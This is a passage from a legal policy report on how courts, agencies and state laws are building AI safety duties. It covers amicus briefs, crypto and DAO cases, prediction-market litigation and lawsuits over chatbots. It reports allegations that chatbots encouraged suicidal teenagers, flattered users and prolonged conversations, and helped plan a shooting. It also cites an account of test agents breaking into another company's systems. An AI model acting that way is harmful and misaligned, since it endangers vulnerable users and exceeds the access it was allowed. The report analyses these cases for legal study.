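Investors can also sue under Rule 10b-5, and their suits have produced most of its case law. The SEC follows these cases and sometimes files an amicus brief on a legal question, usually in an appeals court. At the Supreme Court, the Justice Department files the government's brief with the SEC's lawyers. A brief costs far less than an investigation. If the court agrees with it, the ruling binds every company in the court's territory, and a later SEC chairman cannot withdraw it.

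The briefs have had mixed success. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the government argued that a firm can "make" a false statement by writing it for someone else to issue. The Supreme Court disagreed, 5–4, and said it had long doubted how much deference the SEC deserves on private lawsuits, so the agency's claim to deference in such cases was weak even under Chevron. The government also backed the investors in *Macquarie* and lost.

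It did better in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). Investors said the maker of a cold remedy had hidden reports that the product destroyed some users' sense of smell. The company replied that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Court ruled unanimously for the investors and cited the government's brief to explain how the FDA decides which reports of harm to follow up. A chatbot company with a few reports about suicidal users would face a similar argument.

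In *Janus*, the government told the Justices what a word meant, which they considered their own job to decide. In *Matrixx*, it also explained how a regulator handles evidence, and the Justices had less reason to think they knew that better than the government did. The SEC does not appear to have filed a brief in a private suit over claims about AI.

### How the SEC reversed its crypto cases

The SEC's cryptocurrency cases were a much larger attempt to make rules by enforcement. Under a 1946 Supreme Court decision, a scheme is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The SEC under Gary Gensler, its chair from 2021 to January 2025, argued that most crypto tokens met this test, so the platforms trading them had to register. It sued Coinbase and Binance in June 2023. Coinbase had asked the agency in 2022 to write rules instead, and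 the SEC refused. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal.

A federal judge in New York allowed most of the SEC's case against Coinbase to proceed, rejecting the argument that the major questions doctrine barred it. But in February 2025, a month after the change of administration, the SEC dropped the case. It said it wanted to reform its approach to crypto and that the decision did not rest on "any assessment of the merits". It dropped the Binance case in May.

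The SEC could not undo what a court had already decided, though. In 2024 another New York judge had ordered the crypto company Ripple to pay $125 million over sales of its token to institutions. The SEC and Ripple later agreed to cut the penalty to $50 million, but the judge refused to approve the change and the original penalty stood. Private plaintiffs can also still cite the Coinbase ruling, although it does not bind other judges. States can sue as well, and Oregon's attorney general sued Coinbase under state securities law two months after the SEC dropped its case.

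New leaders could abandon the policy the agency had built through its own complaints, as happened with the FTC's Rytr order, but they could not undo a judge's decision.

### Ooki DAO: who answers for software that runs itself

The CFTC has already had to decide whom to sue when no company runs a program. bZeroX, a small company, built blockchain software that let people trade crypto with borrowed money, but it lacked the licence such trading requires. In 2021 its founders handed control to a "decentralized autonomous organization", or DAO, in which holders of a digital token voted on how to run the software. One founder told the community that this would leave the founders unable to do anything when regulators asked them to comply.

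In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the organisation, by then called Ooki DAO, in a federal court in San Francisco. The agency described the DAO as an unincorporated association of the token holders who had voted. The DAO had no office or officers, so the agency delivered the lawsuit through a help chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum.

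Crypto groups filed amicus briefs arguing that the DAO was a technology rather than an association, and that nobody could tell who its members were. Judge William Orrick held that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an association under California law. The DAO never appeared in court, so in June 2023 he entered a default judgment that imposed a penalty of about $644,000 and ordered the website to shut down.

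The case supports the idea that people cannot escape a legal duty by handing their software to a crowd, and that voting on how the software operates can make someone part of the organisation legally responsible for it. It gives weaker support for holding each voter liable, because the judgment was against the DAO and did not order any individual voter to pay. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner who dissented from the decision to sue, objected that defining members by their votes would discourage people from taking part in governance. That objection has some force for AI safety, since a volunteer would become a member by voting to add a safeguard to a shared model, just as by voting to remove one.

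A private lawsuit went further in 2024, when another federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss claims that large investors in Lido DAO, a crypto service, were partners in it and shared its liabilities. But the same month, a federal appeals court in New Orleans limited the Treasury Department's sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides where crypto came from. The court held that the sanctions statute did not cover the parts of the code that nobody could change or control, because they were not anyone's "property". It relied on *Loper Bright* in refusing to defer to the Treasury.

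Most AI systems have an owner who can switch them off, so courts will rarely need this line of reasoning. It could matter for a model that anyone can download and a loose group of volunteers keeps improving. Under the Ooki ruling, the group might be liable for changes it votes for, but a copy that nobody controls would present the same problem as Tornado Cash.

### The CFTC as a friend of the court

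Kalshi, a New York company, runs a CFTC-licensed exchange where customers trade event contracts, which pay out if something happens, such as an earthquake in a particular city on a particular date. In January 2025 it added contracts on sports, which made up over 90 percent of that year's trades. It advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states". When states that restrict sports betting told Kalshi to stop, it sued them, arguing that federal law preempts, or overrides, their laws.

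The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on licensed exchanges. Since 2010, the Act has defined swaps to include contracts whose payment depends on "the occurrence, nonoccurrence, or the extent of the occurrence of an event" associated with a potential economic consequence. If a football team's victory is such an event, states cannot regulate bets on it at Kalshi, a licensed exchange.

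The CFTC filed an amicus brief on February 17, 2026, in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, supporting a rival exchange that had sued Nevada. Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC files amicus brief in support of prediction markets* (2026) describes the brief as the agency's first formal intervention in the litigation. Michael Selig, the chairman, was then the commission's only member. In testimony to a House committee in April, Selig (2026) claimed exclusive jurisdiction over event contracts and said the agency was asking for comments before considering new rules.

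In May the CFTC filed a second brief, asking the Sixth Circuit to reverse a ruling for Ohio. According to Lofchie's *CFTC Argues for Federal Preemption of State Gambling Law*, the agency argued that sports contracts on the exchanges it regulates are swaps and that state gambling laws cannot apply to them.

*Loper Bright* was mainly useful to the states. The *Amicus Brief of Ohio and New Jersey and 37 Other States* (2026) cited it throughout, together with the 2026 tariff decision. The prediction markets answered that the statute's plain words cover the contracts, so nobody has to defer to the agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Regulatory Path for Prediction Markets Not Slowing Courts*. That argument is sensible after *Loper Bright*, but it makes the agency's brief less important, since a company can quote the statute just as well.

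The CFTC's history also weakened its position. In 2011 it banned exchanges from listing contracts involving "gaming", and in 2024 it proposed to tighten that ban. The Defiant's *Gensler Files Brief Arguing Sports Prediction Markets Fall Outside CFTC Swap Rules* reported that Gensler, who chaired the CFTC when it wrote the 2011 ban, filed a Sixth Circuit brief arguing that sports contracts are not swaps. The weight courts give an agency's view under Skidmore depends partly on its consistency, so the CFTC would have had trouble claiming much.

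### What the appeals courts did with the briefs

Four federal appeals courts had ruled by early December 2026, all on whether to block state enforcement while the lawsuits continue. Kalshi won only the first of these appeals.

That win came in the Third Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), decided 2–1 in April. The court had heard the case five months before the CFTC filed its first brief anywhere. The majority read the definition of a swap literally, reasoning that the result of a game can affect sponsors, broadcasters and local communities. It mentioned the CFTC's expertise and noted that the agency had not acted against any sports contract, but it did not defer to the agency's reading. Judge Jane Roth dissented. On the majority's logic, she wrote, even a bet on a neighbourhood ping-pong match could be a swap, and making it outside a licensed exchange would be a felony (Morvillo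 Abramowitz's *A Swap By Any Other Name* summarises her opinion). The majority answered that Congress had expressly allowed the CFTC and the SEC to "further define" swaps, so the agencies could exclude such cases.

In August, the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), with all three judges siding with Nevada. The court let the CFTC's lawyer take part in the oral argument but gave the agency's views no weight, noting that even the CFTC accepted that judges could decide what a swap is. It concluded that people don't ordinarily call a team's win an "event", and that a swap must concern something inherently tied to an economic consequence. Otherwise, the court reasoned, every casino bet would be an illegal swap.

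The Ninth Circuit conceded that the key words allow "competing, legitimate interpretations". Under Chevron, that finding would have helped the CFTC, at least if the agency had put its reading in a rule. The court relied instead on context and the major questions doctrine, finding it implausible that Congress had used a Wall Street reform law to make the CFTC a national gambling regulator. Americans bet almost $150 billion on sports in 2024, and states have long regulated gambling.

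The CFTC also argued that, despite its 2011 ban, gaming contracts are allowed unless it acts to remove them, and that sports contracts don't involve gaming anyway. The court called this a misreading and twice cited *Loper Bright* in refusing to defer. The citation was slightly odd, because *Kisor* governs an agency's reading of its own regulation. But the CFTC would probably have lost under *Kisor* too, since the court found the ban clear and the agency's position was new. The CFTC had already proposed to change the ban, but the court replied that proposed rules have no legal effect. Kalshi was also hurt by its own argument from 2024, when it defended its election contracts by telling another court that Congress did not want sports betting on these markets.

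The Sixth Circuit did not let the CFTC take part in the oral argument, according to Perera (2026), in *6th Circ. Says CFTC Can't Argue In Kalshi, Ohio Betting Fight*. In September, the court ruled for Ohio and Tennessee in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), rejecting both main points of the CFTC's brief. It held that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts were swaps, and added that the federal statute would not displace the states' gambling laws even if they were.

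The Fourth Circuit in Richmond ruled for Maryland on November 17 by two votes to one (Raymond (2026), *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*). The two judges in the majority gave different reasons (Tupikova (2026), *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland*), and Kalshi said this showed that its opponents had no coherent argument. The company has a point, but both judges rejected the CFTC's position rather than deferring to it.

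The Supreme Court will probably have to settle the matter. In September, New Jersey asked it to decide whether the 2010 law stops states from regulating sports bets on CFTC-registered markets (Dorson 2026, *New Jersey Files Petition For Supreme Court To Consider Prediction Case*). Ohio and 38 other states urged the Court to take the case, as did the National Football League (Tupikova 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). By November 9, three petitions were pending (Vladeck 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). The CFTC was by then doing more than filing briefs. In late October it sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and a day later Utah charged the company and its two founders with felonies.

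The agency has also finalised rules that explicitly put sports contracts under federal jurisdiction, and Kalshi has cited them in asking the Supreme Court to delay its review (Yang, *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case*). Kalshi had already asked the full Sixth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, saying that the proposed rules undermined that ruling (Law360, *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*).

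The new rules remove the 2011 ban, one of the two main grounds for the Ninth Circuit's decision. They also reopen the question, raised in Judge Kenneth Lee's concurrence, of whether the statute allows the CFTC to permit gaming contracts. But they do not change the statute's definition of a swap. The strongest argument for a rule on that point would be the power to "further define" swaps, which Congress gave to the CFTC and the SEC together. Even if the agencies used that power, a court could hold that sports bets fall outside anything they may define as a swap.

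### An agency's brief in an AI safety case

If the FTC filed a brief in a lawsuit over Colorado's AI law, arguing that Section 5 displaces that law, the prediction market cases suggest that the brief would do badly. It would use a 1938 ban on deceptive practices to override a state law on discrimination, another subject that states have long regulated. The FTC would have no equivalent of the CFTC's "exclusive jurisdiction", and its theory about steering chatbots is even newer than the CFTC's theory about sports. A judge could give the brief no weight.

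But the comparison is much less useful for a brief that supports an injured person. The CFTC was asking courts to expand its own power and exclude the states. An agency that backed a family suing a chatbot company for negligence would be asking for neither, and the judge or jury would be deciding what a careful company does, so the major questions doctrine and *Loper Bright* would hardly matter.

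On that question an agency could offer information the parties may not have, as the government did in *Matrixx*. The agency could tell the court which safety tests developers usually run, how often their safeguards fail and what better ones would cost. The CFTC cases offer little evidence of how judges would receive such a brief, since those disputes were almost entirely about the meaning of words. The agency would first need to have collected the facts and be willing to make them public. The FTC has apparently not yet made public the facts from its study of companion chatbots.

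## Lawsuits by families and state attorneys general over chatbots

Most lawsuits over chatbots rest on state law, so the end of Chevron deference did not directly help them. Families sue over deaths and injuries under product liability and negligence law. State attorneys general sue under state consumer protection laws, many of which resemble Section 5 of the FTC Act. By early December 2026, dozens of these cases were pending against OpenAI alone, but no jury appears to have decided one against any chatbot company.

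### How a lawsuit becomes a safety duty

A lawsuit has to get through several stages before it can set a rule for other companies:

1. The plaintiff files a complaint, which says what happened and which laws the company broke.
2. The company usually files a motion to dismiss, arguing that the alleged facts, even if true, break no law. The judge assumes that they are true. The Dispatch stresses that such a ruling decides only whether the case moves forward, not who is right.
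3. In discovery, each side has to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. For an AI company these may include safety tests and staff warnings.
4. Either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Otherwise a jury decides whether the product was defective or the company careless.
5. The loser can appeal, usually by arguing that the trial judge got the law wrong.
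6. If the appeals court publishes its decision, the trial courts below it must follow its reading of the law.

Only the last stage, an appeal, can produce a rule that other courts must follow. A jury verdict binds only the parties, although other companies will notice the size of the damages. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, even in the same courthouse.

Product liability and negligence are mostly state law, and each state's highest court has the final say on that state's law. A published decision by a California appeals court binds trial courts throughout California but not in Florida. A federal judge hearing this kind of case has to predict how the state's highest court would rule, and state courts can ignore the prediction. The U.S. Supreme Court can decide whether a federal defence blocks the claim, but it cannot decide what Florida's negligence law requires.

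### What a family has to prove

The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, is suing OpenAI in San Francisco. Mathias had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. According to the complaint, as described in The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, raised dark ideas unprompted, and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he asked whether he should kill himself.

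| Claim | What the family must prove | Where it is weakest for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | ChatGPT is a product, its design was defective, and the defect caused the death | ChatGPT may count as a service, or the harm may come from its words |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI knew or should have known of a danger that users would not expect, and an adequate warning would have prevented the death | A teenager might have ignored the warning |
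| Negligence | OpenAI owed the user reasonable care and failed to take it, and this caused the death | Nobody has settled what a careful developer does |

A design defect claim doesn't require proof that the company was careless. California judges use two tests. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the second, a version of the risk-utility test, the family shows that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That shift in the burden of proof is a large part of why families want judges to call ChatGPT a product. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. If judges agree, families would have to prove negligence.

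In the petition that joined eight of the cases, the families' lawyers listed five alleged defects: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery that mirrors the user's emotions, prompts that keep conversations going, and round-the-clock availability. Some of these would be easy to change, but others are much of the reason people like the product. A jury comparing risks and benefits might well accept those features for adults but find them defective for children.

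A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew and whom it should have warned. Mathias's father said his son "wouldn't have touched it" had he known of a risk. OpenAI could respond that on-screen warnings rarely stop teenagers. The claim is stronger when the company failed to warn parents, who can take the phone away.

Families can claim negligence whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, but there is no agreed standard of care. Some try to avoid this problem by claiming negligence per se, under which breaking a safety statute can itself establish negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), quoting the petition, counts four such cases among the original eight. The petition cites California's criminal laws on involuntary manslaughter and assisting suicide. These laws are awkward to apply to software, but they would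 spare families from having to show what other developers do.

Causation is a problem for all three claims. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that ends the responsibility of anyone who was merely careless beforehand, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a duty to look after the person. Companies will also point to earlier mental illness. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents the Habib family, says Mathias had no history of mental health problems, which makes his case stronger than most on this point.

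### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot app Character.AI, the company's two founders, and Google. Judge Anne Conway took Garcia's allegations as true because the case was at the motion-to-dismiss stage.

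Sewell started using the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children 12 and over. Its characters stammered, showed the dots that appear when someone is typing, and often insisted that they were real. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, one of which asked him to stay faithful to her. He became withdrawn and quit the basketball team. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told the character that he could come home to her right then, and the reply encouraged him. He killed himself moments later.

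The company argued that product liability law covers tangible goods, not software (Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*), and that the suit was really about words. In May 2025, Conway agreed that courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, citing a case in which a judge had dismissed a product claim over the video game *Mortal Kombat* for that reason. But a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a case where a driver hit someone and the claim concerned a defect in the app. Conway held that Character.AI is a product "so far as" the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

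That line is much easier to draw for Lyft than for a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. A character's plea to come home is an expression, but it is also what the model was built to produce. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, and by that reasoning a plaintiff can trace almost any harmful sentence to a design choice. Another judge could accept her test and still dismiss a similar case by classifying the conversation as expression.

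Garcia's negligence and failure-to-warn claims also survived, the latter because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its dangers. Conway dismissed the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, finding that none of the alleged conduct was outrageous enough (MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025)). She left the free speech defence for a later stage.

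Her ruling on Google may matter more to the largest developers. The founders had built a chatbot model at Google, but in 2021 the company refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They then left and started their own company. Google later supplied it with computing power, and in 2024 paid $2.7 billion for a licence and rehired them. Conway held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, since Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and substantially helped build it into the app. She added that it would not have been enough for the app to use similar technology that Google had made public. If other courts agree, developers will have a reason to check the safety of companion apps they help customers build with their models, but not of apps that only draw on their published research.

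No higher court reviewed any of this. Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties announced a settlement on January 7, 2026 (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). According to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*, Character.AI and Google agreed to add safety features for users under 18, and similar cases in Texas, Colorado and New York were also heading for resolution. The parties did not disclose any payment. Character.AI's bankruptcy in October has since made it uncertain how far the company will keep its promises.

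Six days after the settlement order, a lawyer at a firm that had represented Garcia asked the FTC for its internal records on harm to children from AI, including staff assessments of the risk. Law Street Media reads the request as preparation for future cases, since such records could help prove that the danger was foreseeable. The FTC could therefore help families win lawsuits even if it never brings a case itself.

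### The California cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, four months after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claimed defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The same day, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, such as better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services (Watwe 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). The timing suggests that the suit, or the publicity around it, sped up the announcement, though the company may already have been planning the changes.

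In its answer that November, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death, that it had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). The repeated advice to seek help supports OpenAI on causation but may hurt it on design, because a jury could ask why a system that detected the danger more than 100 times kept the conversation going.

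By then seven more suits had arrived in California, four over the deaths of users and three from living users who blamed ChatGPT for psychological harm. The plaintiffs asked the courts to put these cases and the Raines' before one judge. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son after he had long conversations with ChatGPT. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in February 2026 in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order covered 12 cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. He paused them all and barred further disputes over the complaints until a coordinating judge took over.

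With the cases coordinated, one judge decides the shared legal questions, and the families' lawyers share the cost of reviewing OpenAI's documents. Coordination also slowed the Raines' case, which was several months ahead of the others.

The proceeding has grown since then, but the court has decided little. In August Judge Ethan Schulman, who now runs the proceeding, approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs and warned them to cooperate (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). By December 1 the proceeding included 33 suits, but Schulman had apparently not yet ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product. No trial date appears to be public.

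If the cases are coordinated, a court can decide their shared questions together, mainly whether the chatbot is legally a product and what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o. Courts must still decide causation case by case, because one user had been ill for years and another had not. A win on the shared questions would therefore leave dozens of separate disputes. Mass litigation of this kind usually ends with a few test trials followed by a general settlement.

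A different San Francisco judge has already ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended for the time being and to give his accuser's lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The woman sued anonymously in April 2026, alleging that the man, her former boyfriend, had used ChatGPT in stalking her and would do so again. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim of negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone liable for handing a dangerous thing to a person unfit to have it. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order changed little for the company. The order is temporary and concerns one user, but it shows how quickly a court can act when a plaintiff requests a specific measure against a continuing danger.

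### The Florida State University shooting and the duty to warn

In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that killed Tiru Chabba. The complaint alleges that the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, planned the attack with information from ChatGPT, which encouraged his delusions and told him when the campus would be busiest. According to Rinkerman's summary, OpenAI allegedly failed both to build a chatbot that would not take part in such conversations and to create a way to alert a person who could decide whether to call the police.

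OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State University shooting. It argues that it could not have foreseen the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to raise an alarm that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

American law usually imposes no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* in 1991, partly because psychiatrists are bad at predicting violence. But Florida's highest court holds that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk must take reasonable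 care to reduce it.

Joshi's first allegation fits the foreseeable-risk rule fairly well, because she says the product itself added to the danger. OpenAI's defence is much stronger against the second, which would require the company to act on what a user reveals. ChatGPT's scale also makes reporting hard. The California plaintiffs put its weekly American users at 67.7 million in August 2025. If one in a million were planning an attack, that would be about 68 people. A filter that caught all 68 but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users would produce about 67,700 false alarms a week, or about 1,000 for each real one. Human reviewers could remove most of these, but a court would have to decide how sure the reviewers must be before calling the police about a private conversation.

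Other lawsuits against OpenAI, over a shooting in Canada, allege that staff recommended notifying the Canadian police about a user, but that OpenAI's leaders overruled them and only closed the account. The user then opened another. Edelson PC (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, says that OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly. OpenAI can still argue that the law did not require it to report the user, but it would be hard to argue that it did not know the user might be dangerous.

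If judges impose a duty to warn only on companies that actually knew of a threat, they would reward developers for monitoring less. Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for danger applies here. A duty to run reasonable monitoring would remove that incentive, but courts would then have to decide how closely companies should watch their users.

Florida has gone further than any private plaintiff. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting (Faegre Drinker, 2026), and the state filed its civil suit in June.

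### The states' suits

On January 8, 2026, the day after the *Garcia* settlement order, Kentucky became the first state to sue an AI chatbot company. Attorney General Russell Coleman accused Character.AI of putting profit ahead of children's safety on a platform with more than 20 million monthly users and "a record of encouraging suicide".

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts. With Florida's suit, many of the same claims are now before courts in nine states. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main allegation as unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states say that OpenAI put up a façade, citing its largely abandoned nonprofit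 status, an unkept pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the age rating it gave its app. Their examples of harm include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

This is the FTC's deception theory applied under state law. It lets the states avoid the two hardest parts of the families' cases, because a state generally doesn't have to show that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused anyone's death. The theory has the same weakness for the states as for the FTC, which is that OpenAI could comply by promising less unless the judge also orders changes to the product or the state proves that the practice itself was unfair.

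Besides its advertising claims, Iowa's suit includes a count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, citing the company's own account of agents that broke into another company's systems. If that count survives, a state court may decide, before the FTC finishes investigating the same question, how carefully a developer has to contain its agents.

Taylor, Nolette and Frey (2026) predict in *State Attorneys General Will Dominate Post-Chevron Litigation* that the end of Chevron will make attorneys general among the most important actors in American regulation, both by challenging federal agencies and by defending state ones. The chatbot suits fit this prediction, but the end of Chevron did little to cause them, since Kentucky could have sued on the same grounds in 2023, before Chevron was overturned. The article's survey of state courts is more relevant to later AI rules. *Loper Bright* binds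 only federal courts, and judges in states such as Georgia and South Carolina still generally defer to their own state's agencies, while those in Delaware do not. A state agency's reading of a state AI law could therefore receive deference that federal agencies no longer get in federal court.

### The Meta settlement

The states' cases against social media companies are a few years ahead of the chatbot cases and show how such lawsuits can develop. Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to hook children. In March 2026, plaintiffs won verdicts against social media companies in state courts in New Mexico and California (Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026)). A federal judge then mostly denied both sides' requests for summary judgment in the states' case and set an August trial (Law360's *Meta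 Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*). The trial will be before an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge.

Meta settled that month. Bernard and Hendrix call the deal a landmark and suggest that it made the attorneys general more eager to bring the October suits. The claims in those suits about manipulative design and children's data closely follow those against Meta. Part of the settlement reportedly depends on what Meta's rivals do. That would make sense, because a company that limits its product for teenagers risks losing them to a competitor that doesn't.

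Meta settled nearly three years after the states sued, once it had lost before juries and failed to end the case through motions. OpenAI has not reached that point with any state. If its cases take as long, they will end in 2029, when the models in dispute will probably be long out of use. The states might finish sooner, since their lawyers now have an example to follow and much of the argument about design is familiar.

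### What duties exist so far

| Duty | Status | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Design a companion app without dangerous defects | A federal judge let the claim proceed in *Garcia* | No binding effect; nobody proved the facts |
| Warn parents about an app's dangers | Same | Same |
| Take responsibility for a model built into another company's app | Same, for Google | Same |
| Keep an alleged stalker's account closed and hand over his chats | Temporary order against OpenAI | One user |
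| Add safety features for under-18s | Agreed by Character.AI and Google | The companies that settled |
| Interrupt or pass on conversations with suicidal users | Alleged in the California cases | None yet |
| Test adequately before release | Alleged by families and states | None yet |
| Tell the police about users who plan violence | Alleged after the Florida and Canadian shootings | None yet |
| Protect children's data and check users' ages | Alleged by the October suits | None yet |
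| Contain autonomous agents during testing | Alleged by Iowa | None yet |

The duties that would matter most for AI safety are nearly all in the lower half of the table. *Garcia* comes closest to a general ruling, but it established only that a Florida jury could have heard the case. Eric Goldman, a law professor who often criticises such suits, described two possible outcomes in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Early wins might give plaintiffs false hope, or their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The settlements since then point to an outcome between the two, in which companies pay and adjust their products without any court deciding what duties they owed.

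### Many courts or one rule

There is a good argument for letting many courts work on this at once, because nobody yet knows whether a chatbot should end a conversation with a suicidal user or continue it, and a mistake by one state's courts affects only that state. Judges can read one another's opinions and follow the ones that work. Discovery in one case can also produce evidence that helps in the next, as the Normand firm evidently hoped when it wrote to the FTC.

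But developers release roughly the same model everywhere, so they may have to design for the strictest state. That works if one state's duties are just heavier than another's, but not if the duties conflict. For example, one state could make a company liable for not reporting a threatening conversation while another makes it liable for disclosing a private one. The California plaintiffs cited the risk of inconsistent rulings as a reason to join their cases.

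The Soelberg case shows that risk within a single city. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing OpenAI in the coordinated state proceeding, and his estate is suing in federal court in San Francisco. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case because he doubted that the state proceeding would resolve everything in it (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). The two courts may therefore apply the same California law to the same man's conversations and disagree about whether the chatbot was defective.

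Settlements are the bigger obstacle to clear rules. In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out that a defendant facing many similar cases can choose which ones to fight. It can settle those that would set a bad precedent for it and go to trial in those it expects to win. A family with a strong case has good reason to settle, since a precedent set years later does little for a mother who has lost her son. Over time, published decisions come to favour the company even if it was often at fault. *Garcia* fits this pattern because it produced the plaintiffs' best ruling, and the settlement ended any chance of an appeal on it.

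OpenAI will find it harder to avoid a ruling by settling in San Francisco, where 33 coordinated cases raise the question of whether ChatGPT is a product and settling with one family would leave 32 others. Murphy's order also named the First Appellate District, a California appeals court, to review those cases. If Schulman rules on the question and that court reviews the ruling, its published decision would bind every trial court in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

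## Statutes and voluntary commitments as rivals to the courts

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Thirteen months later, before any judge had ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product, California's governor signed a chatbot law named after their son Adam. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Families in the San Francisco cases are still trying to persuade a court that OpenAI owed their children similar protections.

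Supporters of statutes were therefore right that legislatures could move first, at least in the states. The lawsuits probably helped the law pass. Senator Steve Padilla's office credited years of advocacy by families and safety experts, and quoted the Raines in its announcement. OpenAI, which they are suing, supported the law.

### What the state laws require

| Law | In force | Who must comply | Main duties | Who can sue |
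|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Attorney general; safety staff can sue over retaliation |
| California SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, follow a suicide protocol and remind minors to take breaks | Anyone a violation injures |
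| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed September 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Assess risks to children every year, undergo outside audits and alert parents | Public prosecutors, children and their parents |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Much the same as SB 53 | State officials |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Developers of the largest models | Much the same as SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit | Attorney general |
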